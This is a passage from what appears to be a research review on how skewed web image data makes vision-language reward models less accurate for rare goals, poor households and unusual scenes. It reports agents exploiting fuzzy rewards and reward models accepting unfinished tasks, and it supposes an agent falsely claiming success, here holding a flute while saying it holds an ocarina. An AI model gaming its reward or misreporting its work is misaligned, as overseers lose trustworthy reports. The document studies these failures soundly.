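The places in the pictures matter more here than the people, because a household robot rarely needs to judge anyone's skin tone. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) chose 20 things found almost everywhere, such as houses, kitchens, roads and cars. For each, they took up to a million English captions from each of three datasets, including a cleaned version of LAION. A language model extracted the place names and assigned them to countries using a geographical database. A classifier then discarded pictures that did not show the chosen thing.

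Among captions that mention a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0%. South American countries account for 1.8% and African countries for 3.8%, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Twelve of the fifteen most frequent countries are the same in all three datasets, so switching from one English dataset to another will give a similar mix of countries.

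To check whether countries that appear less often simply have fewer hotels and roads to photograph, Basu and colleagues compared the LAION data with real-world statistics for eight of the things. On average, 34% of countries appeared less than two thirds as often as the statistics would suggest, and 32% appeared more than one and a half times as often. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were frequently in the first group, and the United States was consistently in the second.

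More than half of the captions name no place, and for kitchens and living rooms more than 80% don't. The audit is therefore weakest on the insides of homes, where a household robot would work. A large number of pictures also doesn't guarantee variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the LAION data, but its pictures are less varied, mostly showing mountains, scenic views and bridges. Pictures of Norwegian kitchens could therefore be rarer than you would expect from the country's total.

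### Recognition in rich and poor homes

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP models on about 21,000 Dollar Street pictures whose topics correspond to ImageNet classes. They trained each model on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering for quality or language. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller datasets saw the same pairs repeatedly. The table shows the largest model's accuracy (%) by monthly household income.

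| Pairs in the dataset | Up to $200 | $200–685 | $685–1,998 | Over $1,998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32.3 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 64.5 |
| 10 billion | 33.9 | 46.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 |
| 100 billion | 34.1 | 48.2 | 62.2 | 66.1 |

The model's error rate was about two thirds in the poorest homes and one third in the richest. A hundred times as much data improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points for every group but left the 32-point gap unchanged, as the log-linear rule would predict. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces such disparities, but on Dollar Street only the smallest of their three models shows a clear reduction, from 32.5 points to 29.0.

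More recent model designs don't seem to have closed the gap either. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that predicts how well image models will perform on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and its tests include a 1,600-picture version of Dollar Street. The models with the best scores did better in all income groups, but the gain in percentage points was larger for higher-income homes.

Differences between world regions look much smaller. GeoDE contains 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, which people in six regions contributed specifically for the dataset. Wang and colleagues' largest model, trained on 100 billion pairs, named 93.6% of the African pictures correctly and 96.3% of the European ones, a gap of 2.7 points. The gap was 3.6 points at 1 billion pairs, so more data narrowed it a little here.

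GeoDE is a much easier test than Dollar Street, and the gaps in the two datasets differ less when measured in errors instead of accuracy. The model makes about 1.7 times as many errors on African pictures as on European ones in GeoDE, and about 1.9 times as many in the poorest homes as in the richest in Dollar Street. GeoDE also groups pictures by region, not income, and its contributors, who have a phone and time for online work, may be better off than many of their neighbours.

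Some of the Dollar Street gap probably comes from the labels. The topic "refrigerator" also covers clay pots and cooler boxes, so a model that doesn't label a clay pot a refrigerator is marked wrong. Nwatu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the topics with their own labels and found that about 38% did not match. Mismatches are presumably more common in poor homes, since most topics are named after things found in rich ones.

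How much this affects the reward depends on who writes the goal. If a user asks the robot to put the milk in the clay pot, the reward model only needs to recognise clay pots. But if the developer trains the robot on a standard list of chores that includes "put the milk in the refrigerator", the same model may never reward the robot for putting the milk in that home's clay pot.

### What filters remove

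Developers usually discard most of a web crawl before training. One common method drops image-caption pairs with low CLIP similarity scores. LAION-400M kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. DataComp, a benchmark for data selection methods, keeps the top 30% of pairs in its standard version of this filter.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw pool and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed. Of the pairs with English captions, 48% passed, compared with 30% overall. Pairs with captions in other Western languages, such as Spanish, Dutch and French, had the next-highest pass rates. Most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. Captions that mention LGBTQ+ identities also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

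The filter often widened existing imbalances. In a sample of single-face pictures, face-analysis software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. But the filter didn't reduce the share of every under-represented group. When Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race using CLIP's image vectors, pictures in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often.

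Such software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Hong and colleagues also point out that the captions may differ in quality before any filtering. If websites in one country tend to have better captions, more of their image-caption pairs will pass even an unbiased filter.

Removing pictures does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because the remaining ones may be better for training. Wang and colleagues tested this with three datasets of 5 billion English image-text pairs. The first was a random sample, CLIP selected the second, and a classifier trained on multilingual web data selected the third. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a mid-sized SigLIP model after 30 billion training examples.

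| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Landmarks around the world | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| GeoDE | 93.8 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| Dollar Street, poorest homes | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street, richest homes | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |

The CLIP filter helped slightly on ImageNet and did some harm everywhere else. On Dollar Street, accuracy dropped by 3.4 points in the richest homes and by 0.8 in the poorest, which narrowed the gap between them. The other filter badly hurt performance on landmarks but gave the best results on Dollar Street. The poorest homes may have lost so little because all three datasets were limited to English, which had already removed many pictures from poorer countries before either filter ran.

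### What worldwide data adds

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tests the restriction to English separately. It compares SigLIP models trained on English pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion pairs, so any improvement comes from the mix of data, not from extra training. The table compares the English-only and translated versions, again in per cent.

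| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3 | 54.0 |

Accuracy improved most on landmarks, whose names are rare. A model trained only on English pairs mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while one trained on worldwide data identified it correctly. The average gain on Dollar Street was small, but it came mainly from poorer households. With English data alone, accuracy was 29.9% in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest. Worldwide data reduced this 32.5-point gap to 27.4 points. Both models received the same amount of training, so this is some of the best evidence that accuracy is low in poor homes partly because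 suitable pictures are scarce, and not just because the objects are difficult.

Not all under-represented groups benefited. The fourth test in the table uses concepts that native speakers selected as typical of their culture. Accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but hardly changed for the Tamil and Swahili ones. Worldwide web data may still contain too little from places where people speak Tamil or Swahili.

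Training on worldwide data instead of English data lowers accuracy on the standard tests, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and on Dollar Street pictures from North America and Europe. Pouget and colleagues found that mixing the two avoids most of this loss. With five parts English data to one part worldwide data, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, practically the same as with English alone, and landmark accuracy was 46.4%. With equal parts, the figures were 69.7% and 48.3%. Training a model on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs also restores ImageNet accuracy and keeps part of the gain on landmarks. The opposite order works less well.

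When Wang and colleagues increased their training data from 10 billion to 100 billion worldwide pairs, their largest model improved by less than a point on ImageNet and by about one point on landmarks and on Dollar Street. It improved more at guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture after seeing ten examples from each country, with accuracy rising from 41% to 46%. The model has learned more about what distinguishes homes in different countries, which is probably useful, but a model can recognize that a kitchen is in Togo without recognizing the stove in it.

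Developers can also keep a CLIP filter and change its input. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) describes an experiment that machine-translated captions before filtering, so that images were no longer rejected for having captions in languages such as Swahili. The resulting model did better on GeoDE in every region, with the largest gain in Africa. Its average score across 38 tests also rose by 1.5 points.

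In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) use lists of terms instead of a filtering model to balance common and rare concepts in image-text pairs from around the world. The original CLIP recipe used such lists for English. They extended the approach partly because earlier multilingual versions of CLIP tended to do worse than English-only ones, which gave developers a reason to stay with English.

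### Does everyone have some rare goals?

Most people probably want something unusual now and then. A Canadian with an expensive kitchen may make ocarinas in the basement, and a reward model may give poor rewards for that, just as it does for the family in Togo. If rare goals were spread evenly across people, poor rewards for them would inconvenience everyone without disadvantaging anyone in particular.

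A simple way to compare people is to weight each goal by how often they ask for it. If $w_i(g)$ is the share of person $i$'s requests that concern goal $g$, and $e_i(g)$ is how often the reward is wrong about that goal in the person's surroundings, the person's overall error rate is

$$E_i=\sum_g w_i(g)\,e_i(g).$$

Suppose, as a crude approximation, that the reward is wrong as often as the largest model of Wang and colleagues misnames an object. It is then wrong for 34% of ordinary requests in the richest homes and 66% in the poorest. If the ocarina maker lives in one of the richest homes, one in twenty of his requests is about ocarinas, and the reward is wrong about all of those, his overall error rate is $0.95\times0.34+0.05\times1=0.37$. The rate for one of the poorest households, with no unusual wishes, is 0.66. The hobby has a smaller effect because it accounts for few of a person's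 requests, whereas beds, stoves and toothbrushes come up every day.

The numbers in this example are surely too high for a modern system, and bad labels inflate the 32-point difference. Even if they accounted for half of it, the poor household would still have the higher error rate. So Dollar Street gives good reason to think that rarity clusters by income. GeoDE and the landmark results suggest that it also clusters by region, though less strongly for ordinary objects.

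None of these datasets records what people in different places would ask a robot to do, so $w_i(g)$ is guesswork. People who own few appliances may have fewer chores that require a robot to tell appliances apart. The audits of web data count pictures by country or by the people in them, but not by household income. The scarcity of pictures from poor homes is therefore an inference from recognition results and from what people in richer countries post.

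Basu and colleagues found that the number of captions about a country in the LAION data correlates at 0.84 with the size of its economy but only at 0.22 with its income per person. National averages can therefore mislead, because a large country with many poor people can be well represented while most of its homes are not.

The clustering depends partly on which pages a developer collects. South America accounts for 1.8% of the places in English captions but 26.4% of those in LAION's Spanish captions, so a Peruvian kitchen may be rare only in datasets that leave out Spanish. But adding the rest of the world's languages narrowed the 32.5-point gap between rich and poor homes on Dollar Street by only about 5 points, perhaps because people with very low incomes post few pictures of their kitchens in any language.

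## How a recognition error becomes a reward error

A model can misname an object and still give the right reward, because the reward depends on comparisons with other sentences or other pictures. In a different setup, the same mistake can leave the agent with no reward. Whether a recognition error does harm therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choices and on what else is in the room.

### An agent asked to hold an ocarina

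Suppose an agent in a simulated room can pick up either an ocarina or a flute, and is told to hold the ocarina. The reward comes from the softmax of Baumli and colleagues, with temperature 0.01 and threshold 0.5. The web has many more pictures of flutes than of ocarinas, so the encoders have learned "flute" well and "ocarina" badly. The table shows how similar each picture is to three sentences (the numbers are invented).

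| Sentence | Picture of the agent holding the ocarina | Picture of the agent holding the flute |
|---|---|---|
| "ocarina" | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| "flute" | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| "chair" | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The encoders have learned something about ocarinas, since "ocarina" matches the ocarina picture slightly better than the flute picture. But the ocarina picture matches "flute" better still. If the list of alternatives contains "flute" and "chair", the share for the true goal is

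$$p=\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{26}+e^{18}}\approx 0.27 .$$

This is below the threshold, so the agent gets no reward for doing exactly what the user asked. Holding the flute gives a share of about 0.002, which is also too low to earn a reward.

Now suppose the experimenter leaves "flute" off the list. The ocarina picture gets a share of 0.9991 and the flute picture 0.9975. Both are far above the threshold, so the agent gets the full reward for picking up the wrong instrument. With the same encoders, listing "flute" causes a false negative and omitting it causes a false positive.

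A user who wants the flute has less trouble. With "ocarina" and "chair" as the alternatives, the flute picture scores 0.998, so the agent earns the reward for bringing a flute. The ocarina picture scores 0.73, so the agent would also earn the reward for bringing an ocarina.

If "flute" is on the list, a lower threshold would help the ocarina user. Any value between 0.002 and 0.27 rewards the ocarina picture and rejects the flute picture, because the ocarina picture scores higher. But the experimenter would need some labelled pictures of ocarinas to find this range, and a threshold of 0.2 for every goal would reward many pictures that match another goal better. If "flute" is not on the list, the threshold would have to fall between 0.9975 and 0.9991, a range too narrow to be usable in practice.

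Because Baumli and colleagues use the same random list of alternatives throughout training, a single draw would determine which error the ocarina user gets. If the program drew 50 alternatives from 1,000 goals, the list would include "flute" about one time in twenty.

A list without "flute" works well if there is no flute in the room. The encoders still can't reliably tell the instruments apart, but the agent can't exploit this and only has to avoid picking up the chair.

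A VLM that gives grades doesn't need a list of alternatives, but it can make both errors too. If it mistakes the ocarina for an odd-looking whistle, it may give a low grade to a success. If it recognises only "some small wind instrument", it may give a high grade to the flute. The second error seems quite plausible, because the VLMs tested by Zhou and colleagues often used a general word where they needed a specific name.

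### EPIC distance

Testing a reward by training an agent on it takes a lot of compute, so Rocamonde and colleagues also compared the CLIP reward directly with human labels. They used Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which ignores differences between two rewards that don't affect which policy is best. For example, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what the agent should do.

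The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward $R$ with a standardised version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,a,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $s'$ the state that follows, and the capital letters stand for random states and actions. The extra terms cancel any bonus that the agent collects on entering a state and pays back on leaving it. When the reward depends only on the state reached, as it does with CLIP, this whole step amounts to subtracting the average reward.

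The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For tasks with a clear goal state, $\rho$ is the quantity described earlier, which compares the gap between average success and failure scores with the overall spread of scores.

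A low EPIC distance can hide confusion between the ocarina and the flute. In a sample of 100 pictures, with 50 of the ocarina, 48 of the chair and 2 of the flute, the table's raw similarities to "ocarina" give a distance of 0.12, which looks good. With 25 pictures of the chair and 25 of the flute instead, the distance is 0.40. The reward function and the agent's opportunity to pick up the flute are the same in both cases.

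The choice of pictures therefore matters. For the humanoid robot described below, Rocamonde and colleagues took their pictures from saved versions of the agent in the best training run with their largest CLIP model, and one of them labelled each picture as a success or failure. This sample includes the near misses that this agent produced, but it may lack those that an agent trained on a different reward would find.

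### Teaching a humanoid to kneel

Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to adopt eight poses. They described each pose in one sentence and used the plain cosine similarity as the reward. For each pose, they picked the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

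The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg.

These results required some changes to the simulator. With the original graphics, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view of the robot raised it to 100%. The camera probably helped by making the pose easier to see. The change of colours is more interesting here, because it made the picture more like photographs on the web while the word, the robot and the movement stayed the same. This small experiment tested only one pose, but it suggests that an unusual appearance can spoil the reward for a goal with an ordinary name, much as one would expect for the charcoal stove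 in Togo.

Rocamonde and colleagues found a similar result in MountainCar, a simpler, standard test of learning algorithms in which the agent has to drive a car up a hill. With the usual plain graphics, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was too irregular elsewhere to learn from, and no agent succeeded. After they added realistic textures to the mountain and the car, agents succeeded every time under most settings of the baseline correction.

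Success also depended on the size of the CLIP model. In two training runs per model, kneeling succeeded only with the largest CLIP model then publicly available and failed completely with three smaller ones. Yet the EPIC distance fell smoothly as model size increased, so a slightly worse reward can turn consistent success into complete failure. If this holds more generally, a gap of a few points in recognition between common and rare goals could cause some agents to fail completely while leaving others unaffected.

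### Crossed arms and the lotus position

The robot had a success rate of 100% on the lotus position and 0% on crossing its arms. If frequency were all that mattered, we would expect it to do better on the second pose. Nobody has counted either pose in CLIP's training data, but people with crossed arms are common in web photographs.

Rocamonde and colleagues put this down to visual similarity. A robot with its arms crossed looks much like a robot that is just standing, and so does one with its hands on its hips. They suspect that CLIP could not distinguish such small differences in posture. A seated robot with folded legs looks very different from a standing one. (Standing on one leg may have failed for another reason, because the simulated robot has round feet and perhaps can't balance on one of them.)

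The lotus position and the splits may have been easy partly because their sentences also described them in more common words, which weakens the comparison. The sentence for the lotus position was "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position". Even if CLIP had learned nothing about lotus positions, "seated" and "meditating" would have helped it recognize the pose. The sentence for the splits also mentions gymnastics.

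Still, I think the comparison is enough to show that the quality of a goal's reward depends on more than how common the goal is. It also depends on how closely the nearest wrong outcome resembles the right one, so a rare goal that looks like nothing else may get a better reward than a common goal with a close lookalike. The ocarina is at a disadvantage on both counts, because its name is rare and it can be mistaken for a much better-known instrument.

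### What a baseline sentence can correct

The baseline correction favours movement along the line from a neutral sentence to the goal sentence. On the kneeling task, it brought the CLIP reward closer to the human labels for all four sizes of CLIP, with the largest improvement for the smaller models.

The correction did not fix the low success rates for the three poses. Rocamonde and colleagues compared no correction with strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A strength of 0.2 made little difference, and the higher values made the results worse.

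The wording of the sentences may be part of the reason. The goal was "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", while the baseline for all eight poses was "a humanoid robot". The line between them therefore includes both standing up and crossing the arms. If standing up changes the text encoder's output more than crossing the arms does, a robot standing with its arms by its sides is already most of the way along that line. A baseline such as "a humanoid robot standing up" might have isolated the arms better, but the published experiments don't include one.

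The ocarina has a similar problem. The change from "a robot hand" to "a robot hand holding an ocarina" includes holding something and holding an instrument, which also apply to the flute. At full strength, the correction gives two pictures the same reward whenever they lie at the same point along the line, even if they differ in every other way. It could therefore discard the ocarina's round shape.

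"A robot hand holding a flute" would be a more useful baseline, because the line would then run from the wrong instrument to the right one. But the user would have to know that CLIP confuses the ocarina with a flute. The text encoder would also need to have learned how the two instruments differ, which is doubtful if it has seen few captions about ocarinas.

### Opening common and less-known apps

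Baumli and colleagues came closer to comparing common and rare goals. They trained an agent to open the phone app named in an instruction, using one set of ten common apps and another that added fifty less well-known ones. The agent's only training reward came from a CLIP-type model, and the researchers used the true outcome to check its progress.

The paper's charts show separate training curves for the two sets, but the text doesn't give figures for either set or compare them. Even exact figures would be hard to interpret. The larger set includes the ten common apps, so its average mixes common and rare ones. Learning to open sixty apps is also harder than learning to open ten, even if the reward is equally good. The alternatives in the softmax differ between the sets too, because the program draws them from the set of goals. A fair comparison would need results for each app from one agent.

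Across Baumli and colleagues' tasks, which also included finding, lifting and placing objects in a simulated home, true success rose along with the CLIP-based reward, though a gap between the two remained throughout. They did not see agents exploit the reward's mistakes so much that true success fell while the reward kept rising, at least during their training runs.

An agent can learn something from a reward that isn't very accurate. Baumli and colleagues tested models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on recorded attempts in the simulated home. Larger models had better precision and recall and produced better agents. But the precision scale on their chart ends at 0.30, so even the largest model probably gave most of its rewards at moments when the agent had not succeeded.

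We can learn more about frequency from an experiment with the wording of the goals than from the two sets of apps. Baumli and colleagues compared four phrasings of the same request, changing the app's name as needed: "Open Gmail", "Open the Gmail app", "Screenshot of Gmail" and "Screenshot of Gmail on Android". Agents did better with the more descriptive phrases. The researchers suspect this is because captions on the web usually describe pictures and seldom give commands.

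This resembles the renaming experiment of Parashar and colleagues, except that it measures the behaviour of a trained agent, not just recognition accuracy. The goal stays the same while its wording changes, but the phrases also differ in meaning. "Open Gmail" describes an action, while "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" describes the resulting screen, which the model has to recognise. The gain may therefore come from a clearer description as well as from more common wording.

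### Failures with ordinary doors and windows

Rewards of this type can also fail badly on common goals. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a door, closing a window and pressing a button. They mostly used LIV, an image-text model for robotics, and compared rewards based on its similarity scores with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average success rate over the ten tasks.

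| Reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 |
| Similarity only, with baseline correction | 0 |
| Success signal only | 37 |
| Success signal and similarity | 28 |
| Success signal and similarity, with FuRL | 76 |

Adding LIV's similarity score to the success signal made the agent perform worse on average. With CLIP's score instead, the agent reached 38%, about the same as with the success signal alone.

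In the window task, the robot's gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door task, it moved to where it would be after opening the door, without opening it. That position presumably made the picture look more like a finished task, and the agent got stuck there. Fu and colleagues call such rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the general meaning of the instruction but not the details.

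"Door" and "window" are common words, so the frequency of the goal's name can't explain these failures. Fu and colleagues blame the difference between the model's training pictures and the simulated scenes. As with the humanoid, the simulated pictures may be unusual even though the words are common. The tasks also depend on details that take up little of the picture, such as contact with a handle. That may help explain why the same kind of reward worked for several whole-body poses but for none of these tasks.

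FuRL leaves the pretrained encoders unchanged and adds a small trainable network to each. It then uses the agent's own attempts to correct the scores. For a picture $o^p$ from a successful attempt and a picture $o^n$ from a failed one, it minimises

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;r(o^n)-r(o^p)+\delta\big),$$

where $r$ is the similarity reward and $\delta$ a margin. The loss is zero once the successful picture scores higher by at least $\delta$. In the ocarina example, the similarity reward differs by only 0.01 between the two instruments, so a margin of 0.05 would push their scores apart. Another term of the same form makes later pictures from a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones.

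The method needs at least one success before it can make these comparisons, and an agent stuck next to the door may never succeed. FuRL therefore has a second agent, trained only on the success signal, take turns with the first. It also uses a picture of the completed task to rank failed attempts at the start, though it still reached 70% without this picture. No method solved either the peg insertion task or the task of moving an object to a target.

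All this depends on a reliable success signal. In a simulator, the program can check whether the door is open. But someone who wants a robot to hold an ocarina may be using a pretrained model because they have no such check.

Newer research still finds these problems with similarity rewards. *RMTL* (2026) reports that the score from a frozen VLM hardly changes for most of a manipulation task because the gripper spends many steps far from anything the goal sentence describes. *MARVL* (2026) illustrates the misalignment with the same button-pressing task that Fu and colleagues used. Newer VLMs seem to do better when they rate attempts and a reward model learns from the ratings. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a reward learned this way followed the progress of expert demonstrations much more closely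 than CLIP did on three Meta-World tasks.

### Do newer tests compare common and rare goals?

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to break down reward accuracy by how frequent the goal is or how popular the app is. Several break it down by other factors, such as device type in *OS-Themis* (2026) and task length in steps in *UI-Genie* (2025).

The closest thing to a comparison by popularity is *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team with 272 recorded attempts at desktop tasks. Human annotators decided whether each attempt succeeded, and VLMs judged the same attempts. With the stricter of two prompts, the best single model, GLM-4.5V, had a precision of 84% on tasks in the browser Chrome, 79% in the code editor VS Code, 75% in the image editor GIMP and 69% in the word processor LibreOffice Writer.

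This is weak evidence for an effect of popularity. Chrome is surely the best known of the four programs, but with the other prompt its figure was only 73%, slightly below GIMP's 75%. The samples are also tiny. For Writer, 9 of 13 accepted attempts were real successes, so a single different verdict could change the figure by almost 6 points. All four programs are well known, so the benchmark provides little evidence about obscure ones.

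The Youtu-Agent Team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's wrong verdicts and attributed 19 to mistakes in reasoning, 16 to mistakes in reading the screen, and 8 to missing knowledge about the software. In one of the last 8, an agent told to enlarge the text on the screen magnified the whole screen instead. GLM-4.5V accepted this, apparently because it did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two. Errors of this kind would probably be more common with obscure software, but the team didn't test this.

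*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer test, gives a better idea of which errors dominate. In it, 27 VLMs judged 1,019 attempts by agents on the web, phones and desktop computers. Three people had labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict in 89.7% of cases. On 284 especially hard attempts it scored 69.7%, no better than rejecting every attempt would have scored, because 70% of them were failures.

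Every model's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for two thirds of all errors. The models relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it had done. When Sun and colleagues removed the text describing the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the models saw altered average accuracy by less than half a point.

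This could be a particular problem for rare goals. Suppose an agent picks up the flute and writes that it is now holding the ocarina. A judge that can't identify the object in the picture has little evidence besides the agent's claim. A modern judge would then be more likely to reward the flute than to withhold the reward for the ocarina. But this is speculation, because Sun and colleagues sorted their results by platform and type of failure, not by how familiar the apps were. They did find that failures from misreading the screen were harder to catch than failures from bad planning.

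Using several models as judges would not necessarily help. The top judges tended to be wrong about the same attempts, and a majority vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best model alone. Sun and colleagues don't examine whether shared gaps in web data cause these shared errors, but that explanation would fit the finding that the same concepts are rare in different web crawls.

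The strongest judges are also expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Many cheaper models accept almost anything. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, caught only 1.5% of the failures among the hard attempts. Sun and colleagues trained a smaller open model to judge agents, and it caught 57.6% of those failures and would cost about $68 for the same training run. They trained it on attempts where several strong judges agreed, so it could still learn mistakes that all of those judges share.

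## What an agent learns from an uneven reward

An agent learns slowly or not at all if its reward barely distinguishes success from a near miss, and if some failures score highly, it learns to repeat them. Both problems could occur with rare goals. Udandarao and colleagues include the letter opener among the rare concepts they tested. A reward model trained on few examples of letter openers may give similar scores to everything on the desk, or a high score to a knife.

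### Why a small gap slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the first problem mathematically for language models. Their policy $\pi$ receives a prompt $x$ and produces an output $y$ at random, with some outputs more likely than others. Training raises the expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The key quantity is the reward variance,

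$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs that the policy produces independently for the same prompt. The variance is high if the reward clearly separates the things this policy is likely to do.

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $T$ the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount. Razin and colleagues prove that

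$$T\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the penalty, the length of the outputs and the network, but not on the variance. As the variance approaches zero, the time grows without limit. This holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training. It also holds however accurate the reward model is, because pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

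If two outputs score almost the same, making one more likely at the other's expense hardly changes the expected reward. The objective is then nearly flat, so the training algorithm has almost no slope to follow.

Suppose a policy either succeeds, with probability $p$, or narrowly misses, and the reward gap between the two outcomes is $d$. The reward variance is then $p(1-p)d^2$. In the invented scores from the first section, the gap was 0.06 for putting a mug on the shelf and 0.01 for an ocarina. If the policy succeeds in 10% of attempts with either object, the variance for the ocarina is 1/36 as large, and the theorem's minimum time is 3.3 times as long. For the simplest policy, with one adjustable number and no penalty, the slope is $p(1-p)d$, so the actual learning time is six times as long.

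The variance also depends on how often the starting policy succeeds. If it succeeds with the ocarina in only 1% of attempts, the variance falls by another factor of nine. Robot policies presumably start out less skilled with unusual objects, so a rare goal may begin with both a small gap and few successes.

The theorem averages the variance over all prompts, so it gives only a weak bound when one agent learns many common goals and a few rare ones. But it builds on an earlier result that applies to each prompt separately and shows that a prompt with low variance has little influence on training. If rare goals have low variance, the common goals determine most of what the policy learns. This may even help with rare goals, since a robot that learns to grip mugs will probably get better at gripping ocarinas, though it won't learn to tell an ocarina from a flute that way.

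### Why rescaling is not enough

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. Multiplying the ocarina's scores by six would therefore raise their variance, but it would also multiply the noise by six. Suppose differences in lighting and camera angle add noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the scores. For the difference between the average scores of successes and near misses to be twice its standard error, a developer needs about 2 attempts of each kind with the mug and 72 of each with the ocarina, whether or not the scores are rescaled. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so it amplifies the noise for prompts where successes and near misses score almost the same.

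Noise also adds to the variance, so a high variance isn't always good. Razin and colleagues tested this with a small language model, using a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five new reward models and made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true scores without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, the compressed model had a variance of 0.11, while the other five ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

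The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, while the other five ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. Yet the true reward rose much more slowly when the policy was trained on the compressed reward. Across the rewards tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with that rise, at 0.94.

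Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes began to fall. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, that the more strongly a method optimises a reward, the more accurate the reward has to be.

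### Rewards for failed attempts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied the second problem in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbs ladders and collects keys. In Minigrid, it visits objects in a given order, and in Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft, it gathers materials and fights monsters. The games give few rewards, so the researchers wrote step-by-step instructions and used a fine-tuned CLIP model to reward the agent for following them. For comparison, other agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The table shows a score based on how reliably agents completed the steps.

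| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, latest picture | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP, latest picture, and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| CLIP, recent changes, and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

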